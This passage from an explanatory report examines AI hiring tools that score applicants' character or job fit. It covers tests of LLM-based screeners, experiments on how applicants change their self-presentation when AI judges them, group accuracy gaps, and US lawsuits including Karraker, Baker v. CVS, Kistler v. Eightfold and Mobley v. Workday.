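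Rhea and colleagues found the same emphasis in other work on hiring software, including an audit of HireVue by the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing. They attributed this to auditors' focus on legal liability for discrimination. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, approached AI recruitment tools through privacy law, but it also warned that recruiters may be influenced by scores that "might have limited scientific validity".

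Harver bought Pymetrics in 2022. The audit covers code from before the sale, so it provides no assurance about Harver's current games or the company's claim that games reveal an applicant's values.

### LLM-based screeners in 2026

Privacy International, a British campaign group, ran the newest product test. In early 2026 it signed up for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and in July it published the results as *Humanless Resources?*. Both platforms score how well applicants match a job rather than their character. The test is relevant here because Talenteria used OpenAI's LLMs, and vendors can use the same kind of model to score personality.

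Privacy International created ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. The job descriptions came from its own past vacancies, according to its *Technical Annex* (2026). It then sent the same CV to all ten adverts for each role. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist CV. Manatal's scores varied less, with eight of the ten copies of the technologist CV scoring 28%.

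Whether a range of 1.73 points is large depends on how much real applicants differ from one another:

reliability = 1 − (variance of the random error / variance of all applicants' scores)

Ten draws from a bell curve span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so Talenteria's range suggests a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.56 points. The reliability would be respectable, about .92, if real applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, but poor, about .68, if it were 1 point. Privacy International's test included no real applicants, so it can't show which standard deviation is closer to the truth.

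Random error in the scores matters for applicants near a cut-off. When Privacy International set the pass mark at 6, two of the identical legal officer applications scored below it. The software should have rejected both, but it left them unsorted, along with one that had scored 7. It also rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83, but not others with the same score.

Scores from Talenteria's AI video interviews also varied. Privacy International gave scripted answers in 16 sessions, and for the legal officer job the same script scored anywhere from 4.9 to 6.0. Some of that variation could come from differences in delivery, or from glitches in which the AI interviewer repeated a question or stopped until prompted, but real applicants would face both too.

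The researchers also asked ChatGPT to write a CV from each job description. These CVs scored higher than the human-written ones on both platforms, even though one contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". The most likely explanation is that their keywords matched those in the job descriptions.

Another finding is less convincing. Privacy International added a requirement for "Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French, or Spanish-language proficiency" to a Manatal advert, and the score rose from 60% to 70% although the CV listed no language qualifications. English was on the list, so the software could reasonably have inferred proficiency from a CV written in English.

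Manatal did not reply. Talenteria (2026) accepted that AI scoring "may involve some variability" and pointed out that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. It said it had since replaced the GPT-4-generation model with GPT-5, changed its scoring, and let recruiters override the AI's score. The company releases a new version about once a month. An audit of such a product can therefore be out of date by the time it is published, and different software may score two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart.

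Academic researchers have mostly tested how general LLMs assess CVs, rather than testing commercial products. *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026) found that when an LLM has to choose between two CVs, their order significantly affects which one it picks. The study treats readiness for use as a property of the whole system, including its prompts, screening rules and permissions. If that is right, test results for an LLM, good or bad, don't necessarily carry over to the products built on it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) suggests that many smaller companies and government agencies use LLMs essentially unmodified, in which case tests of general LLMs would apply to them fairly directly.

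Outside auditors do not seem to have published a comparable test of the personality or values scores from a current LLM-based product. An employer that has such a product could run such a test itself by resubmitting a few dozen old interviews unchanged and counting how many applicants change tiers.

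## Experiments on how applicants respond and who is misjudged

Some applicants change how they present themselves when they know or guess that software will score them. An audit that submits the same recording twice can't measure this, because the applicant's behaviour stays constant. The software may also make more mistakes about some groups than others, and good average agreement with observers can hide this. Researchers have run experiments on both problems.

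### What people do when they expect AI to judge them

People describe themselves as more analytical when they think AI will assess them, as Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025). They ran 12 studies with 13,342 people. In the basic design, they told some people that AI would assess them and others that a person would, then asked both groups how they approach tasks. Scores in the table run from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more analytical, and d is the gap in standard deviations.

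| Setting | People | Assessed by AI | Assessed by a person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a real job on Upwork | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | .25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | .44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 5.46 | 5.00 | .30 |
| Imagined application, with a third group that nobody assessed | 1,138 | 5.85 | 5.60 | .26 |

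These effects are fairly small. With a d of .30, about 62% of the people assessed by AI would rate themselves as more analytical than the other group's average self-rating. The Upwork result is the closest to real hiring but also the least certain, because the researchers couldn't assign freelancers to the two adverts fully at random.

In the last study in the table, the group that nobody assessed averaged 5.42. People therefore exaggerated a little for a human assessor and more for AI. Participants described themselves twice, some days apart, and some faced a different assessor each time. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% would have passed only under AI assessment.

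That figure overstates the effect, because people also answer inconsistently. The published averages and test statistics imply a correlation of only about .26 between the two sets of answers. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 20% would have passed on one particular occasion and failed on the other even if the assessor had made no difference.

The effect seems to come from a belief that AI values analysis over intuition. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to write why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the effect disappeared, though about a fifth of that group quit at the writing task. Telling applicants that AI does the first assessment and a human makes the final decision, as many employers do, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

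In an exploratory analysis, people assessed by AI also put less emphasis on ethical and social considerations, which, unlike being analytical, are a matter of character. An employer that uses AI to look for conscientious, considerate people may be encouraging applicants to hide those qualities.

In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues tested whether people lie more when they expect an AI to evaluate them. They gave 466 people a mock video interview and then asked whether they had invented stories or borrowed other people's experiences. Those who expected an AI evaluator admitted to more of this than those who expected a human, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers told a third group what the AI would assess and how, and this group reported no more deception than the people who expected a human.

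They then repeated the experiment with 398 people applying for a real two-hour writing job that paid $50. The AI group again admitted to more deception, by 0.42 points, and the explanation again reduced it, though most people in every group admitted to very little. Outside evaluators, who had first read a sample of each person's writing, also noticed more embellishment in the AI group.

In the first experiment, the interview platform also gave each person an "affinity" score, based on facial expressions, that the vendor says covers politeness, trustworthiness, compassion and cooperation. The group that admitted to the most deception scored highest, at 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 in each of the other two groups. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what a measure of trustworthiness should show. According to the University of Georgia's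 *Interviewing with AI?*, human evaluators generally marked down the people who exaggerated, while the AI did not.

Two other experiments found the reverse. In *Is anybody listening?*, Langer, König and Hemsing (2020) found that 124 people deceived less and gave shorter answers when they expected automatic evaluation. In *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews*, Suen and Hung (2025) also found that applicants made things up less when AI assisted the assessment. The details of the software may explain the disagreement. Suen and Hung's earlier experiment with real applicants, *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024), found that some AI interfaces increased deception and others reduced it. There is good evidence that applicants adapt to AI, but no general rule about whether they become more or less honest.

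Some applicants drop out rather than complete an interview. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. When applicants only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% for a live online interview and 40% for a recorded one. Well-qualified people left too, and women were five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. The recording put people off much more than the AI did, since telling them that AI would evaluate the interview lowered completion by only three points, which could be chance.

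### Faking on questionnaires and in interviews

Supporters of interview scoring often present it as a solution to faking. Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* describes automated video interviews as a possible alternative to questionnaires, which applicants can fake just by guessing which answers the employer prefers. To fake an interview, an applicant has to produce a plausible story.

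That makes faking harder, but people still do it. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites experiments in which people got higher interview ratings when told to answer as they would for a real job than when told to be honest.

Test publishers disagree about how much faking matters. Hogrefe warns that it makes scores less valid. Hogan Assessments' *Can Job Applicants Fake Personality Tests?* argues that it doesn't matter if people try, partly because nobody passes or fails a personality test. But employers who rank applicants by their scores are effectively passing some and failing others.

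Faking distorts a ranking mainly when some applicants do it more than others, because equal faking would leave the order unchanged. Suppose a fifth of applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation, the rest answer honestly, and the two groups are otherwise alike. If the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, the people who exaggerated will get about 55% of the jobs. An employer that uses such scores to select for honesty could therefore hire more dishonest people than if it chose at random.

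### AI-written answers and "authenticity" flags

An LLM can now supply a plausible story and fill in the questionnaire. Thomas, which sells personality assessments, ran its own test and concluded in *The truth about AI and personality tests* that using an LLM for the questionnaire gives applicants no advantage. This is most believable when the employer wants an unusual profile and keeps it secret. If the job advert asks for someone organised and calm under pressure, an LLM or the applicant can easily tell which answers to give.

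Written and spoken answers are probably easier to fake with an LLM. In Privacy International's test, CVs written by ChatGPT outscored human-written ones. Software that scores only a transcript can't distinguish an applicant who is remembering an event from one who is reading out an LLM's account of an event.

Some vendors have responded by trying to detect AI writing. Lee, Worley and Takatsuji (2025), in *Quantifying truth and authenticity in AI-assisted candidate evaluation*, describe a pilot of AlteraSF, their company's software, on what they say were 1,700 applications. The software works in four steps:

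1. It splits a CV into factual claims.
2. It writes questions about those claims for the applicant to answer.
3. It scores the answers from 0 to 5 for "claim validity", meaning how likely the claims are to be true, and for fit with the job.
4. In its latest version, it flags repetitive or unusually regular writing as a possible sign of AI help or copying.

The company calls the applicants its system judges most truthful and suitable "diamonds", meaning they score above 4 for claim validity and 5 for job fit. In the software jobs, which attracted 1,385 of the applicants, the system questioned the authenticity of about 12% of all submissions but about 60% of those from the 30 diamonds.

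One of the signals is low entropy, which means that the text is easy to predict. The standard formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next word. If four words are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so their writing often has low entropy, but so does a terse technical answer or a phrase that everyone in a profession uses.

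Predictability also doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. Changing "I managed four people" to "I managed nine people" can turn a true statement into a lie while barely affecting its entropy. The check may flag an applicant who asks an LLM to tidy up an accurate account of their work, but it will pass someone who invents a job in their own distinctive prose. Using an LLM could still be dishonest if the employer had forbidden it, but the flag can't show whether the applicant broke that rule or simply writes predictably.

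Lee and colleagues concede that flagged text usually indicated AI-assisted drafting rather than deliberate falsification, that concise technical writing sometimes caused false positives, and that factual validity and authenticity vary independently. These concessions undercut their claim that patterns of "linguistic authenticity" can help to assess truthfulness. They also don't report checking applicants' claims against employers' or universities' records. The claim validity score mainly shows whether an applicant's answers are consistent with their CV, so a careful liar could still score well.

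### Average scores and accuracy

A tool can treat groups unequally by giving one group higher scores on average or by being less accurate for one group, and either can happen without the other.

A difference between groups' average scores may reflect a real difference in the trait, an error, or both. If the women in a pool of applicants are more conscientious than the men, an accurate tool will give them higher scores on average. The error is the part of the gap that would not appear in a trustworthy measure of the trait. To detect unequal accuracy, researchers have to calculate the correlation between the tool's scores and that measure separately for each group.

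A tool can give two groups the same average score and still be much less accurate for one of them. Suppose a tool's scores correlate .40 with job performance among men and 0 among women, and the employer hires the top-scoring half of each group. Men and women would be hired at the same rate, but about 63 in every hundred men hired would be good at the job, compared with 50 in every hundred women. The most capable women would also have no better chance of being hired than the least capable.

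Zhang and colleagues, whose study found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged extraversion much more accurately than conscientiousness, also tested whether average scores differed between groups. The table shows how many standard deviations higher women scored than men, on average.

| Source of the score | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | .10 | .42 |
| Human observers | .31 | .48 |
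| Smaller model trained on observers | .44 | .68 |
| GPT-3.5 | .37 | .31 |
| GPT-4 | .31 | .40 |

The gap between men and women in extraversion was three times as large in the human observers' ratings as in people's own answers, and all the software reproduced the larger gap. GPT-4 roughly matched the observers on extraversion without access to their ratings, so it probably responded to the same differences in how men and women talked, or learned similar stereotypes from its training text.

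The trained model and the observers both rated men and women about 0.2 points apart on conscientiousness. The model's scores were bunched closer together, so its gap was larger relative to that spread (.68, compared with .48 for the observers), though the difference between .68 and .48 was not statistically significant. This matters to applicants because employers rank them, and when scores are close, a small gap in points can change many people's ranks.

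The LLMs, which read only transcripts, gave extraversion scores that correlated less with attractiveness (.10 to .12) than observers' scores did (.25). Correlations with age and education were generally weak.

Software that receives only an applicant's words, without a name or photograph, can still pick up patterns related to gender. Sapia.ai's *Gender differences in language* cites research that predicted people's gender from their social media posts with more than 91% accuracy.

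### Accents, transcription errors and disability

Speech recognition makes more mistakes for some speakers, which should be a problem for any tool that scores transcripts. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, tested this on two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed every interview once by hand and four times by software, then trained and tested scoring models on each version.

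The commercial speech recognition services were less accurate for one group than the other in nearly every comparison by sex, race or whether English was the speaker's first language. But these errors did not meaningfully change the gaps in average scores or make the scores less accurate for any group, probably because each score depends on hundreds of words and a few scattered mistakes make little difference. This is one of the few studies to test for both gaps in average scores and differences in accuracy between groups.

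The result is reassuring about ordinary accents. It is much weaker evidence about people whose speech the software can barely transcribe, because a handful of them would hardly affect the results for a large group. A tool could pass every test in the study and still give a meaningless score to an applicant with a severe stammer.

There is little controlled evidence on disability. For a thesis, Hilliard (2025) interviewed neurodivergent adults about recruitment tools, and disabled applicants have made formal complaints, but neither can show how often the software misjudges people. Disabilities vary so much that a general sample will include very few people with any particular one. If a study had ten participants who stammered and found a correlation of .50 between their scores and observers' ratings, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −.19 to .86. To find out how often the software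 is wrong, vendors would need to recruit disabled people specifically and run separate tests for people whose conditions affect speech, facial movement or reaction time.

### Recruiters and software scoring the same interviews

Vendors reply that human interviewers are biased too, so the software only has to do better. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Koenig et al., 2023), which HireVue hosts on its website, reports that software can score answers as accurately as human judges, with little or no disadvantage to protected groups.

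Avery and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of recruiters with an AI tool. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool independently scored the same 1,019 interviews from the technology jobs, using the same criteria. The tool read transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. Both scored competencies such as communication, dependability and composure, so the study only partly tests character screening.

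The AI's scores and the recruiters' scores correlated at .43. The AI scored women .25 standard deviations above men, while the recruiters scored them .11 below. The AI scored Black, Hispanic and other under-represented minority applicants .19 above white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them .14 below.

| | All interviewed | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
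| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The AI's shortlist was more diverse than the recruiters', but it matched the make-up of the applicants less closely. Women were about 1.55 times as likely as men to reach the AI's top quarter, while men were about 1.18 times as likely as women to reach the recruiters' top quarter. In HireVue's own study of call centres, women scored slightly lower than men, so which sex scores higher can vary with the job and the applicants.

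To compare the accuracy of the AI's and the recruiters' scores, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Both relationships are weak, equivalent to correlations of about .14 and .08. When the researchers put both scores into one equation, nearly all the predictive value came from the AI's, though the difference between the two was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The scores predicted about equally well for men and women, and for different racial groups.

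The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above .80 with their scores for every later answer, which suggests that they formed an early impression and kept it. For the AI, these correlations were .49 to .56. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the working day and became less predictive.

This supports the vendors' reply, but as in the study of MBA graduates' photographs, the outcome depends partly on what employers like. The employers may have favored the same fluent answers that the software scored highly, or used similar software themselves. It is also hard to tell from the LinkedIn data whether women deserved their higher AI scores. Researchers would have to check whether men and women with equal scores did equally well, but if employers discriminate, even equally capable men and women would not find jobs at the same rate.

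## Complaints and lawsuits brought by applicants

Unlike experiments, which measure scores across a group of applicants, complaints and lawsuits describe what happened to particular people, and they sometimes reveal details that a vendor wouldn't publish. But an allegation is one side's account. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal. A company that loses this ruling may still turn out to have done nothing wrong.

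Applicants have mostly relied on laws that don't require them to prove a score was inaccurate. This makes the cases easier to bring, but it also means judges have rarely had to consider whether a tool measures character.

### Disability and medical examinations

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from giving applicants a medical examination before offering them a job, even if the examination is relevant to the work. If another kind of test tends to screen out people with disabilities, the employer can still defend it by showing that the job requires it. Whether an employer can legally give a personality test before making an offer therefore depends largely on whether the test counts as medical.

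In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), three brothers sued a chain that rented out furniture and appliances. Employees who wanted a promotion had to take nine tests, including 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. One of its true-or-false statements was "I commonly hear voices without knowing where they are coming from." The company would not promote anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the tests. Both sides agreed that the rule for job applicants applied to these promotions.

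Rent-A-Center said it used the MMPI only to measure personality. It compared what the depression scale measures to how people feel when their team loses the World Series. Judge Terence Evans, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, asked why a company would reject a manager for feeling sad on the wrong day. He reasoned that either the test was a very poor predictor or it measured more than a passing mood.

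The court used guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work. The guidance lists seven signs that a test is medical, such as whether a health professional interprets it and whether its purpose is to reveal an impairment, and a single sign can be enough. The lower court had thought it decisive that no psychologist interpreted the brothers' answers. The appeals court disagreed, because a person with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and could lose the promotion, whoever read the results. It held that the MMPI was a medical examination because it was designed partly to reveal mental illness and it hurt the prospects of people who had one. The trial court then ordered the company to remove the scores from its premises, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. MTTLR's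 *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) explains that another federal appeals court had taken a different approach to the MMPI. Whether the test counts as medical can therefore depend on where the applicant lives.

The same EEOC guidance puts most character screening outside the rule because it treats tests of "honesty, preferences, and habits" as non-medical, including a test that shows only whether an applicant is likely to lie. Emotional stability is the trait most likely to cause legal trouble, since it overlaps with anxiety and depression. Software that scores it from speech might mark down a depressed applicant even though nobody designed it to detect depression. The *Karraker* court relied on both the design of the test and its effect, so a tool that had the effect without being designed for it would be a harder case.

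Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes Kyle Behm's complaints about an ordinary personality test. Behm, a student with bipolar disorder, applied for a minimum-wage job at a Kroger supermarket and heard from a friend that the test had "red-lighted" him. Some of the questions reminded him of a Big Five test he had taken in hospital. After other employers rejected Behm in a similar way, his father, a lawyer, notified seven companies that he planned to bring a class action under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Big Five questions about mood and worry could easily lower the score of someone with bipolar disorder who answers honestly, even though the questionnaire is not a diagnostic test.

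### The ACLU's complaints

In *In re Aon Consulting* (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, a large consultancy that sells hiring tests. The complaint covers a personality test called ADEPT-15, a video interview tool and a test of cognitive ability. The ACLU alleges that Aon's marketing is deceptive and that the products discriminate by disability or race.

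The ACLU says that traits measured by Aon's ADEPT-15 questionnaire, such as positivity, emotional awareness and liveliness, are unnecessary for most jobs and closely linked to how doctors define autism, depression and anxiety. According to Legal Dive, the video tool allegedly uses AI to pick out remarks that match the ADEPT-15 traits, so any problem with the questionnaire would also affect the interview. Law360 reports that the ACLU had also filed a charge with the EEOC on behalf of a biracial, autistic client. Aon has said that its tests follow legal and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other checks.

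The overlap between the traits a test measures and an autism diagnosis is a good reason to expect autistic applicants to score differently, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. To measure the gap, researchers would have to compare autistic applicants' scores with those of other applicants. The ACLU's evidence on race is firmer, but it comes from the cognitive test, on which Aon's own research reported different average scores for different racial groups.

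The complaint against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue concerns an employee with a hearing disability who applied for a promotion, took a HireVue interview and did not get the job. According to Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025), she allegedly received AI-generated feedback advising her to "practice active listening". The ACLU treats this as evidence that her disability counted against her. It also alleges racial bias "upon information and belief", meaning it believes the claim but doesn't yet have direct proof. Both companies have denied the allegations.

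If the complaint is accurate, advising someone with a hearing disability to listen better is an obvious failure, but it doesn't prove that she was denied the promotion because of the software. To find out, someone would need to compare her transcript with what she said, have people rate the recording, and learn how much weight Intuit gave the result. The speech recognition study by Hickman, Langer and colleagues can't rule out her account, because it has little bearing on speech that software can barely transcribe.

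The newest complaint most resembles *Karraker*. On October 6, 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, mainly over Emotify, a test the company sells as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU says that this closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions. It argues that Emotify is therefore probably a medical or psychological examination, which both the ADA and California law forbid before a conditional job offer.

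*Karraker* doesn't settle whether Emotify is a medical examination, because the MMPI was a clinical test and Emotify only resembles one. Criteria could argue that some jobs require reading emotions. That would help it against the claim that the test unfairly screens out autistic people, but not against the claim that it is a medical examination, because relevance to the job is no defence before an offer. The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's personality tests and AI video interviews. It asks for an investigation, and its claims are not yet findings against the company.

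### Lie-detector laws

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, the 1988 federal ban on lie-detector tests, covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices when their results support "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". Labor Department regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", so the Act does not cover integrity questionnaires. On this wording, software that claimed to detect dishonesty in an applicant's voice would be more likely to fall under the ban than software that scored a transcript.

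The Massachusetts statute is broader. It covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" that someone operates, or whose results an examiner uses, to help detect deception, verify truthfulness, or give a diagnostic opinion about someone's honesty. It applies to tests "purporting" to do these things, so an employer can't avoid the law by showing that the test doesn't work. Job applications must also carry a notice that lie-detector tests are illegal.

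*Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (2024) applied this statute to an AI-scored interview. Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job at CVS, a pharmacy chain, in about January 2021 and took a HireVue interview. He says the questions in such interviews included "What does integrity mean to you?" and "Tell me about a time that you acted with integrity." He alleges that HireVue sent recordings to Affectiva, another company's software, which analysed facial expressions, eye contact and tone of voice, and that CVS then received an "employability score". He quotes HireVue as saying it could help with "lie detection" and tell whether an applicant had "an innate sense of integrity and honor". His allegations describe the product before HireVue finished phasing out facial analysis.

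Baker's main claims were that the interview was an illegal lie-detector test and that CVS's application form lacked the required notice. CVS asked Judge Patti Saris to dismiss only the claim about the notice. It argued that the statute didn't let individuals sue over a missing notice and that Baker had suffered no real harm. Saris rejected both arguments in February 2024. She wrote that the statute lets people sue over any violation of the subsection that contains the notice rule, and that a notice would have prompted Baker to look at the interview more critically. She did not decide whether the interview was a lie-detector test.

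Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that Baker and CVS settled in July 2024, so no court will decide their case. The law firm Verrill says the terms are confidential. Other applicants then sued other employers, mostly for omitting the required lie detector notice. By May 2025, the number of such cases was growing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025). An employer can violate the notice rule without using any AI, so one can learn little about interview software from the number of these lawsuits.

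A later case did test the main argument. Saint Cyr, an applicant, sued JPMorgan over its use of HireVue interviews, which he said could evaluate traits including integrity. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the lie-detector claim because Saint Cyr had not plausibly alleged that JPMorgan used the interviews to detect deception, and it was not enough that they could be used that way. The judge allowed the claim about the missing notice to proceed.

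This ruling protects employers that buy a communication or customer-service score, but it offers less protection to those that buy a score explicitly for honesty, because their purpose would be much easier to prove. AlteraSF's "claim validity" score, which estimates how likely an applicant's statements are to be true, seems closer to the statute's "verification of truthfulness" than anything Saint Cyr described. A vendor that calls its character test a measure of honesty helps to keep it outside the ADA's rule on medical examinations, but in Massachusetts makes it look more like a lie detector.

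### Scores as consumer reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 defines a consumer report to include information about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that employers use in hiring. Companies that assemble or evaluate such information for others are consumer reporting agencies. They must take reasonable steps to make their reports as accurate as possible, and must investigate when someone disputes an entry. An employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get permission before obtaining a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

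In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), two applicants argue that these duties apply to AI hiring scores. Eightfold sells software that ranks applicants and gives each one a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal in December 2025. Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft in July 2025 and received an automatic rejection two days later. Neither got an interview through Eightfold. They say nobody told them about a report, showed them one or let them correct it.

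The lawsuit concerns character only in part. Eightfold's description of the Match Score, which the plaintiffs quote, refers mostly to skills, job titles, seniority and similarity to successful employees. The link to character comes from the privacy policy, in which Eightfold says it may draw inferences about an applicant's "predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert". The plaintiffs have not seen their reports, so they allege what data went into them "upon information and belief".

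The source of the data may decide the case. If Eightfold only helps PayPal analyse what applicants sent to PayPal, it resembles a supplier of office software. If it adds information from other websites and employers, it looks more like a background-check company. The plaintiffs allege that it collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. Eightfold told reporters that it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, and it says that the platform uses data from applicants and customers. The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's advertising, which describes more than 1.5 billion data points and profiles of more than a billion people. Much of that may be training data about other people, and whether learning from their careers counts as assembling information about Kistler is a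 separate question.

Federal guidance from 2024 supported the plaintiffs' reading. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a company could fall under the FCRA if it collected data to train a scoring algorithm for employers, or used outside sources to produce the scores. The Trump administration rescinded that guidance in 2025, as Built In notes, but a court can still reach the same conclusion from the statute.

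The case has moved from state to federal court, where Eightfold asked for a dismissal in April 2026. *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (MLex, 2026) summarises the company's final brief on that request, in which Eightfold argued that it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports. As far as is known, the court has not yet ruled on the merits of that argument, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated it as open in October.

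The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation without proof of financial loss, so a class of one million applicants could claim at least $100 million. The right to see a score might matter more to applicants than damages. An applicant could easily correct a wrong job title, but disputing "introvert" would be harder, because the company would first have to say what evidence would show that the label was wrong. The FCRA theory fits social media screening better than it fits Eightfold, because companies such as Ferretly and Fama openly search outside sources.

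### Suing the vendor

Discrimination law mainly regulates employers, so a vendor can say that its customers made the hiring decision. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of that defence. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of HR software, in February 2023. According to Judge Rita Lin's order in the case, he claimed that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

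Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none of them. How strongly this counts against Workday depends on how hard the jobs were to get. If he had a 2% chance of getting each job and the decisions were independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be about 13%. With a 5% chance each time, it would be below 1%. But the decisions may not have been independent, since all the employers used Workday, and this is part of his argument.

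In July 2024 Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be an agent of its customers, but did not find that Workday had discriminated. Federal discrimination law treats an employer's agent as an employer. Mobley had alleged that employers handed part of the hiring decision to Workday, whose tools recommended some applicants and rejected others. The maker of an ordinary spreadsheet would not become an agent just because an employer used it to sort applicants, since a spreadsheet doesn't make such recommendations.

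In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people aged 40 or over could ask to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) says that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar". He had to show that the applicants were alleging a shared policy, Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring claims over a policy's unequal effects.

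The ruling of June 22, 2026 widened the case in some ways and narrowed it in others. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe four decisions:

- Claims under California law can proceed even for applicants and jobs elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct under that law, whether or not its customers are liable.
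- Jill Hughes can pursue a disability claim that the software used signs of illness, such as medical leave, as stand-ins for disability.
- FaithLinh Rowe cannot add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because she had not asked permission to add it.
- The plaintiffs cannot add a theory based on how Workday hires its own staff, for the same reason.

The last two decisions were about procedure, so they don't show that the claims were false.

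*Mobley* has had little to do with character scores so far. Mobley alleges in his complaint that personality tests required by some employers could reveal mental health conditions, but the main rulings concern screening and ranking in general, and none assesses whether a personality score was valid. The case matters to vendors of character screening because the agency theory would apply to them too. A vendor whose software rejects applicants for low conscientiousness takes part in the decision at least as much as one whose software rejects them for lacking a qualification.

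### How common the harm is

These cases can't show how often character screening harms people. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many applicants the software scored and having a reliable way to tell which of them it misjudged, and lawsuits provide neither. They come from the few applicants who suspected that software had rejected them, found a lawyer and had a claim that the law recognises. Behm learned about his red light only because he had a friend at the shop. Most people in his position would have received a standard rejection or heard nothing, so there could be few cases even if the software harmed many applicants.

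The number of lawsuits also depends on how easy they are to win. A missing notice in Massachusetts is simple to prove from the application form, and one law firm can file the same claim against many employers. Showing that a personality score unfairly excluded someone requires the employer's data and an expert to analyse it. Lawsuits over missing notices can therefore become common while lawsuits over unfair scores stay rare, regardless of how applicants are treated.

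Even a lawsuit that survives for years may not bring out the evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results in giving legal advice. Settlements can also keep evidence from coming out, as in *Baker*. Government investigators have become less likely to uncover it, since the EEOC told its offices in September 2025 to close charges based only on a test's unequal effects, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

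A case can establish that a particular kind of harm is possible, and occasionally that it happened. *Karraker* did this for a clinical test used to decide promotions. No case against an AI product has yet produced a comparable judgment about a character score. If the claims against Aon, Criteria or HireVue reach judgment, the most useful evidence would be the scores of all applicants, including those who never complained.

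## What US federal and state rules ask employers to prove

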